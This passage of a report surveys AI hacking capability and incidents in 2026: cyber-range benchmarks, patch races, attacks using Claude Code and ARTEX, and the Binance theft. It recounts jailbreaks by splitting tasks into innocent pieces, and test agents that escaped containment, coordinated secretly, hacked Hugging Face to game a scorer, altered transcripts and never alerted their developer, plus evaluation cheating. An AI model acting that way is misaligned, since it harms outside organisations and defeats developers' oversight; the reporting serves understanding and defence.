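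The best models thus succeed more often than not at a task that would take an expert 20 hours, well beyond the ten-hour horizon above. The main reason is probably their larger token budget. Lyptus allowed two million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, while AISI allows 100 million on its ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the ranges, found that each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs only about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

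Irregular's own set of ten long attack scenarios requires a model to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It succeeded every time in shorter exercises on attacking networks.

Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52 per cent of Irregular's evasion tests compared with 51 per cent, although it was much better at nearly everything else. This may be the most important result for an attack on a bank or a power company, because those organisations employ people to look for intruders. A model that gets caught about half the time may still do a lot of damage to a small business with no security staff.

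### Causing the effect

In an ordinary data theft or ransomware attack, the attacker has done most of the work once they control the network. To cut off electricity or water, they usually also have to reach operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Two tests are relevant to whether AI can do this.

The first, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial plant. Seven steps is a short chain, and the simulation has a deliberate route through it, so it is much easier to attack than a real plant. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but that attempt didn't test its ability with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first. GPT-5.5 also failed. Within weeks, a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to solve the range, succeeding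 in three of ten attempts.

Dragos, an industrial security company, ran the second test with OpenAI on a mock power plant. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said Dragos told the model almost nothing about the plant. On its own, the model distinguished the plant's industrial devices from its ordinary office computers. It then found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, which tell circuit breakers to open when a line has a fault. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic that decides when a breaker trips. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber and adds that OpenAI refined its safeguards after the testing.

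This reconnaissance is impressive, and it weakens the hope that unfamiliar equipment would stop a model trained mostly on ordinary software. But neither account reports that the model opened a breaker or caused an outage, and neither gives the number of attempts. The testers were also checking OpenAI's safeguards, with requests ranging from mapping the network to taking unauthorised actions on devices. Blacking out a city would take more than knowing what makes a breaker trip, because it also depends on how utilities run and back up their systems.

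### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no security software or defenders who respond to the attack, and they don't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The designers also deliberately included a route for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's single takeover that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

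Irregular's tests close some of these gaps. Its real-system challenges have no planted route, and its evasion exercises measure whether a model can avoid detection, but they do not pit the model against a security team that can change passwords and disconnect computers during the attack. Irregular says that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Other shortcomings of the tests make the models look less capable than they are. A cap on computing lowers scores, and a determined attacker could spend far more than $85. But AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, with models sometimes getting the answer without doing the task as set. Cheating inflates scores, though finding an unexpected way around a test is arguably the skill that worries people.

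The two leading companies have drawn different conclusions from fairly similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical", the top level on its scale. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, though it says the model is getting closer to the upper tier. Mowshowitz reports the same rating for Mythos 5.2 and asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

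Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself, invent new methods of attack and keep its access to a network as defenders react. OpenAI's top level is mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. A model could easily meet OpenAI's standard but not Anthropic's, and the best models seem to be at that stage.

### The race to patch

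Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to find software flaws, but attackers can act on what they find sooner. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to report it to the software's maker and wait for a fix. The maker has to write the fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and then every user has to install it. Skipping the checks is also risky, because a faulty fix can cause an outage.

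The release of a fix also limits how long users can safely wait to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this skill by giving a model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that repairs it, then asking it to build an exploit. Mythos 5.1 produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs.

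Attackers move even faster when someone else has already written the exploit. Researchers often publish proof-of-concept exploits to demonstrate that a flaw is real, and the security company CrowdStrike found that attackers picked up 88 per cent of newly published ones within 48 hours. That figure covers only flaws with a published exploit, which are the easiest to attack, and attackers may not have broken in with every exploit they picked up. But an organisation that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks.

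Many organisations are slower than that. NotPetya, the June 2017 worm that caused $10 billion in damage, spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. Gallagher describes repairs in critical infrastructure as "glacial", which suggests that power and water companies have not caught up since.

OpenAI's search of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, shows how AI can make the queue longer. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the kernel, the core of the system, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had written 166 with the same setup. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the whole search cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 per exploit.

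Accounts differ on how many of these flaws now have fixes. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with suggested patches and that work on other fixes was continuing. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, says the maintainers had patched everything. The first account is more specific and, given the numbers, more plausible. Even if the maintainers have patched everything, companies that build Linux into routers and other devices still have to pass the fixes on to their customers.

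### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Many security specialists think AI will favour attackers for a while and defenders in the long run. Attackers would benefit first mainly because fixes take time to install. A defender has to patch every computer, since an attacker needs only one that is unpatched, and AI speeds up the discovery of flaws far more than it speeds up a hospital's approval of a software update. The CrowdStrike figure and the Linux backlog both support this argument.

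The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers feel handicapped by the limits on OpenAI's defensive programme, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. However, OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support people who protect critical infrastructure, and is using computing power to fix open-source software for free.

Defenders may have the advantage in the long run because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and its makers can look for them before anyone else sees the code. The search can also be cheap. When AISI had several models look for flaws in its own research platform, one of them found, for under £150, a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. The cause was a misconfiguration that took five steps to exploit, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

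Firefox is the best available test of whether the flaws run out. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that each round of work with a new Claude model had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he said in the same statement that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Each model seems to exhaust the flaws it can find, and then the next model finds more. As long as that continues, a program cleared of every flaw that existing models can find will still be vulnerable to the next one.

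Checking everything with one model may not protect a defender even against attackers using other existing models. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found.

Defenders have also had an advantage because they have the source code, the readable form of a program, which outsiders often lack. Anthropic relies on this when it lets the public version of Mythos search source code for flaws but blocks searches of finished programs. Astra weakens this advantage. It was tested on working out what a finished program does without the source code, and it solved 88 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four attempts.

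The argument that defenders will benefit in the long run is therefore strongest for products like browsers, which update themselves and have rich, attentive makers. It is weakest for old industrial equipment, which its owner rarely updates and whose maker may no longer exist. The services in the October report depend on both kinds of product, so a water company could wait many years to see the benefit.

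### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most criminals cannot use the strongest models with the safeguards off, as the testers do. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to make Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, write exploits for publicly documented flaws. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions it succeeded by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous part, but this method took a lot of manual effort.

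Open-weight models lack comparable safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in its evaluation. For attackers without access to the restricted models, how much AI can help therefore depends largely on what the open-weight models can do.

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 individual problems, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the range result less because it has fewer ranges than problems. The open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full range run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2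 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The estimate is limited because it compares open models only with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI says it cannot predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Three months after Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 had not matched them. It averaged 17 steps on the company range, about the same as Opus 4.6 in February. It never gained full control of the target on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

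GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. If the lag is as long as it was in 2025, the model could appear as late as July. All of these dates fall before 9 October 2027, when the insiders' forecast ends.

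## What damage have attackers using AI done so far?

Attackers using AI have broken into more than 200 organisations since mid-2025, mostly to steal data. None of the publicly known attacks cut the public off from banking, power or water. The costliest by far was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People carried out most of that attack, and the AI tool they used belonged to Binance.

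The attacker was human in all the cases below. Incidents in which AI agents attacked someone without being told to, such as the Hugging Face break-in, raise different questions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small technical tasks and presenting each one as routine work.

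Claude scouted the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. At one technology company it searched the databases for proprietary information and grouped what it found by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of a stolen password, or the amount of data to take.

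Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the attack's "tactical operations". If the company counted individual actions, thousands of routine scans would raise AI's share, even though a few human decisions may have mattered more. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls the attack the first documented AI-orchestrated cyberattack, but notes that some researchers doubt it was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported.

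The harm is hard to measure. Some of the break-ins succeeded, but nobody has estimated the value of the stolen information. Anthropic said the hackers were very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

### ARTEX and the FBI warning

Most of the 2026 cases involve ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The user sets a goal, and a group of AI agents plans and carries out the steps. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT.

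According to CafeF's *AI hack miễn phí đang nhắm vào các ngân hàng*, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 and took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership in November and began selling a paid version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to any of the attacks.

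The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises its main points:

- Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against targets in finance, government, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and other industries.
- Some went from choosing a target to holding privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers or something close to them, in under three hours.
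- ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and staff apps, that get less attention from security teams than a company's main products.
- People with little technical skill can use it to run several attacks at once.

The evidence behind the list of industries is weaker than the list suggests. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the FBI named no hospital or government department that attackers had definitely breached with ARTEX. The three-hour figure also appears in an earlier Microsoft report about a single Chinese group, so the FBI may have been repeating Microsoft's finding.

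That group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state, was behind the largest ARTEX case. In October it broke into the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software, and used the access to target ConnectWise's customers. Microsoft, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), says the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to more than 2,250 customers, though some accounts of the FBI warning say the attackers gained access to that many. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customer environments, about 7 per cent of that number, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Microsoft adds that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attacker took any data.

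The same group's fast attacks don't always succeed. Over five days in October, it made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, at up to 2,900 a minute. CafeF reports that Microsoft recorded no successful sign-in during that attack.

Amazon runs decoy systems that attract hackers and record what they do. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a group's ARTEX agents searched these decoys for passwords to commercial AI models, and that the group used the stolen accounts to pay for more searches. The account owners may therefore have been funding the attacks, which could continue for a long time even if most attempts fail.

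### The South Korean banks

The October report cites the thefts from South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 as an example of the damage one person can do. CrowdStrike published the main technical account on 7 October, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) gives the details. The attacker mostly used ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, to find weaknesses and break in. A person wrote the instructions and later asked an AI assistant where to sell the stolen data.

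The FBI puts the number of people affected at about 67,000. Two lenders account for nearly all of them, with roughly 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) lists another 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The Shinhan breach exposed customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which would be very useful to a loan scammer. None of the reports mentions money missing from customers' accounts.

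The attacker got into one bank through a service that lets brokers check the progress of a loan, and into another through a system that helps employees work from their phones. This fits the FBI's point about neglected systems. The thefts are weak evidence about the security of the computers that hold balances and process payments, because banks guard those much more closely.

South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was one person or an organised group. CrowdStrike concluded with only "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it did not match the attacker to any known group. The most personal clue is a résumé that the attacker asked an AI tool to write for a security researcher in Guangdong province. The attacker first entered a birth date that would make the researcher 19, then gave the age as 26. The Business Times' *China-based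 suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

Arete, another security company, blames the thefts on Storm-3358, which Microsoft describes as a Cambodia-based group that attacks banks mainly in Southeast Asia. That is also doubtful, because Microsoft says the group began using ARTEX in October, and the Korean thefts began in September. Curi's "one person" explanation is possible but unproven.

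### The European Commission

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026. It told the public on 19 November, a few hours after Politico broke the story. At a press briefing that day, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the attack "an AI generated cyber campaign" and said the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool, as Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports.

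European Commission staff lost some internal tools for around ten days, including the systems for medical expenses and for salaries, leave and timesheets. Email kept working, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The Commission had taken the applications offline as a precaution, so the length of the outage reflects its caution more than the attackers' power.

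Little else is known. Regnier would not say who was responsible or name the tool, but an EU official told Politico that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified ARTEX. Regnier also said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a theft affecting some of them, and Politico reported that the attackers might have obtained a large amount of personal data. Nobody has explained how much of the attack the AI carried out, so "AI generated" could mean anything from a fully automated attack to a person using AI to look for weak spots.

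### Binance

The theft from Binance is much better documented, because the exchange published an incident report on 3 November 2026. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) both summarise it. The attack took more than four months:

1. In June a Binance engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.
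2. In September the hackers posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a "coding assignment", which infected that employee's work computer.
3. On 20 October they used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of the engineers had permission to put new software on Binance's systems.
4. Nine days later they used that permission to run a program that emptied the wallets.

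The hackers therefore used AI as a tool in one step of the attack and as bait in another. People did the research, invented the recruiters and talked an employee into opening the file. Neither summary explains how the internal tool gave the hackers control of the other devices. The tool may have had more access than it needed.

The loss was more than four times the previous record for a cryptocurrency theft, the $1.5 billion that hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves the hackers with roughly $3.45 billion, and it has promised to cover customers' losses. It also stopped withdrawals for about two days, then reopened them in stages. Of the cases here, this one came closest to cutting people off from their money, though only from money they held at one cryptocurrency exchange.

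The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, but North Korea denies it. The FBI said it had watched the group convert the stolen assets into another cryptocurrency, which is stronger evidence of who was responsible than anything in the South Korean or European cases.

### Did more AI mean more harm?

| Case | What AI did | Measured harm | Did a service stop? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
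| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Data theft at some of about 30 targets | None reported | Very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group (Anthropic) |
| South Korean banks, September–October 2026 | Found weaknesses and broke in | Data on about 67,000 people | None reported | Probably a Chinese speaker (CrowdStrike, moderate confidence) |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Much of the scanning and the sign-in attempts | At least 162 customer environments compromised | Cloud backup, for several days | Storm-0940 (Microsoft) |
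| European Commission, October 2026 | Unclear | Staff tools offline for about ten days | Internal tools only | Unknown |
| Binance, June–October 2026 | Helped with one step | $6.3 billion, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted | Withdrawals, for about two days | TraderTraitor (FBI) |

The most expensive attack relied least on AI. AI did far more of the work in the 2025 campaign and the South Korean thefts, which both ended in data theft with no reported financial loss. Based on these few cases, AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how much damage an attack causes.

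The target and the attackers' patience explain more. TraderTraitor spent months on one company that held billions of dollars in a form that thieves can move within minutes. ARTEX users usually try hundreds of organisations in a few days and take what they can from badly protected systems, which tend to hold less of value.

But this does not mean that AI makes attacks less harmful. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of AI from the skill of the people using it, and stolen state or company secrets may be worth a great deal even though no one can price them. AI can also be important to an attack while doing little of the work. The AI tool at Binance helped with only one step, but that step gave the hackers the permission they needed. Without it, they might have found another way in, or the theft might have failed.

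None of the attackers stopped an essential public service. When a service went down, the victim had usually switched it off. The Commission did so as a precaution, and ConnectWise took its cloud services offline while it investigated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of Microsoft's findings. Such shutdowns can still hurt customers, and a bank or water company that found intruders in its network might also have to decide whether to shut down services.

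### How anyone can tell that AI took part

The best evidence is a record of the attacker's conversation with the AI. CrowdStrike had this for the South Korean thefts because the attacker left session histories and settings in publicly accessible folders on a server. In a separate case, the research firm OpenAnalysis found complete installations of Claude and of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on a hacked computer. According to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the attacker had copied the agents and their histories onto servers that other people also controlled. In both cases, a more careful attacker would have left far less evidence.

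Even a good record of a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Claude itself gave the answers, because Claude Code can run other companies' models. The South Korean attacker had connected some sessions to GLM-5.3 and to Grok 4.6. Agents' own reports of success are even weaker evidence. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents describing what they had achieved on other systems, and Amazon said it could not verify those results.

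Without such records, investigators have to judge from an attacker's behaviour whether AI was involved. Microsoft says that ARTEX uses no new techniques, but that its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in a victim's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed", but warned that this may change once someone builds a stealthy one. For now, investigators are most likely to notice the uses of AI that leave the most obvious traces. An attacker who asks a model for advice and then types the commands by hand may look like any other hacker.

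For some attacks, the only public evidence is an official's statement. On 11 October 2026 hackers changed the settings of refrigerators at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. Food spoiled overnight and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that the hackers also hit several small hydroelectric plants, with what the French cybersecurity agency called "moderate effects". A second wave in November affected refrigerators at French blood banks. These attacks did more physical harm than any case in the table. One shop owner estimated that the October attack cost tens of millions of euros across the country.

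US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 12 November that the hackers had used a Chinese AI model. The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reports no evidence for this. Bessent also spoke of 150 shops, not 700. The French agencies blamed an Iranian military unit because of the computers the hackers used, similarities to the unit's earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi. Iran denies responsibility. Nothing in the published accounts of the French findings points to AI, and security experts thought the attack looked easy, since some of the equipment was obsolete or ran old software. Bessent may have had secret intelligence, but the public evidence gives no good reason to count this as an AI attack.

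It can be hard to tell whether an attack even took place. In November a ransomware gang called n0n claimed to have caused outages at Visa and JPMorgan. Both companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). Criminals gain a reputation from such claims, and companies have an interest in denying them.

### Which attacks become public

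AI companies can see misuse only of their own models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only those banned accounts whose actions it knew enough about, so they are probably not typical. A user who asked one vague question, for example, would leave too little to study.

The larger gap in the public record concerns models that nobody monitors. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, were the most common in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company can report what they do with it. For this reason, and because Anthropic publishes more about misuse of its models, Claude probably appears in a larger share of reported attacks than of actual ones.

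Commercial interests also affect the record. Anthropic's disclosures make its models look powerful and its staff alert, although they also include the embarrassing admission that criminals used its product. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against the attacks they describe. Their findings are still worth considering, since few others have the data, but a security company has little reason to publicise the many attacks in which AI made no difference. Some victims may prefer to blame AI rather than an old password, while others say nothing, as the Commission did for four weeks.

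Retellings also tend to drop the qualifications attached to large numbers, as happened with the October report. According to iAfrica, CrowdStrike found that the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The figure of 140 may count organisations the group attacked, rather than those it breached.

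Counts of ARTEX itself similarly don't measure how many criminals use it, because some of the installations belong to legitimate testers. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 servers with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet on 4 November, which it thought represented about 815 separate installations. Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host the program.

### How far one attacker can reach

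One person with AI can now attack more organisations than a small team could by hand. In summer 2025 a hacker used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies. Claude gathered information on the victims, broke into their networks, selected the data to take and wrote the threats, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). A year later the South Korean thefts affected at least five lenders in about two weeks, and local media counted at least nine banks as targets.

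In October 2026, police broke up a South Korean hacking gang. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that its ringleader and six accomplices stole 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities, over roughly a year. The ringleader began using AI heavily in August, and police say the operation then grew considerably, even though officers arrested the six accomplices between July and September. The ringleader was self-taught but had worked in penetration testing, so the case isn't good evidence that AI turns amateurs into capable hackers.

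The gang demanded about $270,000 in total from 38 victims, but only one paid and the gang netted $226, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. AI had made the break-ins easier, but the gang still had to frighten people into paying, and it recruited strangers online to make the phone calls.

Shutting down a sector would need a different kind of attack. To stop banking in South Korea, an attacker would have to disable the main systems of several large banks at about the same time and keep them down while the banks tried to restore them. The thieves of September and October reached a brokers' service and a staff app, and there are no reports that customers were unable to pay or withdraw money. The thieves may not have been able to go deeper, but they also had no reason to try, because a thief who wants to sell customer data gains nothing by closing the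 bank. Spies, too, usually want the systems they enter to keep running. The attackers with the most experience of ARTEX have therefore mostly been people who did not want to cause an outage, so their record is a poor guide to what someone who did could achieve.

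## Could AI agents cause a major attack on their own?

AI agents have already broken into companies without anyone telling them to, so the fear behind the October report is partly based on real events. Those break-ins did little damage. In the best-documented case, Hugging Face had removed the intruders before OpenAI realised they were its own agents. The attack Amodei described in September would need agents that can find their own computing power, spread from machine to machine and survive attempts to remove them. Agents have done some of this in laboratories, but no one has reported them doing it outside.

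### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes his worry that in six to 12 months an AI swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled without their owners' knowledge, and a persistent one would survive attempts to remove it. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least 20 times NotPetya's, and expected the figure to keep rising if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

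The sentence is weaker than many of the headlines about it. It is about what a swarm could do, and a swarm might have the ability in March 2027 without ever using it. AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026) likewise warns readers not to treat the six to 12 months as a deadline by which AI will take control. The claim is also conditional. Longer extracts in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* show that Amodei meant a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, more capable but with a "similar level of misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

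The warning was about an ability that might exist by September 2027. That does not support the words "is inevitable", which Curi used as the link text for Sabin's article about the warning. Greg Notch of the security company Expel, one of the sceptics Sabin cited, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei gave few specifics.

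### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym to test the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental one that it never meant to release. It turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI wanted tens of thousands of agents to work separately on the problems, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had escaped from their test environment, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their test environments will contain agents.

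OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives their explanation, which is that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers as legitimate. The agents already had a way to produce those answers, whereas early accounts said they went to Hugging Face to get them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, calls the attack an "offshoot" of the cheating. OpenAI's technical report does describe agents searching Hugging Face for solutions, which may be how their interest in the company began.

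So the agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face, but their modest aim didn't restrain them much. They often recognised that hacking a real company was outside their task, but most continued. One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems, citing ethical risks, but kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several of its services' passwords and keys, but no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) counts five customer datasets among the material the agents reached. Amodei himself described the economic damage as "minimal". The clearest outage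 was at OpenAI, where heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service on 4 July, a few days before the attack.

The agents got as far as they did partly because they were skilled and partly because OpenAI missed several chances to stop them earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alarm about one of the tests on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to halt it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained an administrator's powers over the internal service. The company made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

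The published account may still be incomplete. METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from a single week, and relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. The OpenAI agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

Hugging Face has since closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and set up alerts that reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI stopped running and training the experimental model on 25 July and locked away its files. It also paused some of its work on more advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Under OpenAI's new alert system, staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports OpenAI's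 estimate that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have left enough time to prevent it, but only if the team had made a better decision than the staff on duty did in June.

### Other unintended attacks

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. The company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three victims had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic blamed operational mistakes more than the models' aims, but acknowledged that the effect on real organisations was unacceptable (Virtualization Review, 2026). Each case involved a single agent, so these incidents are weaker evidence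 for a swarm than the one at OpenAI.

That summer, Meta also admitted that its models had reached other organisations' systems without permission, according to Red Sky Alliance. AISI described agents that invented identities and tried to add something malicious to a live open-source project.

Anthropic's main response was to promise independent safety evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Amodei made the promise in his September essay, and Altman made the same one for OpenAI within hours. Both companies say they slowed development because of safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

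More cases came to light in September. Franzen, citing Reuters, writes that researchers linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a site where programmers download ready-made code. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, noted a few days later that RubyGems had not confirmed the link. If the researchers are right, RubyGems is a more worrying target than Hugging Face, because one bad package can reach every company that installs it. Researchers also found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and tips. OpenAI acknowledged that incident. The posts did little damage, but the agents had found another way to coordinate unnoticed.

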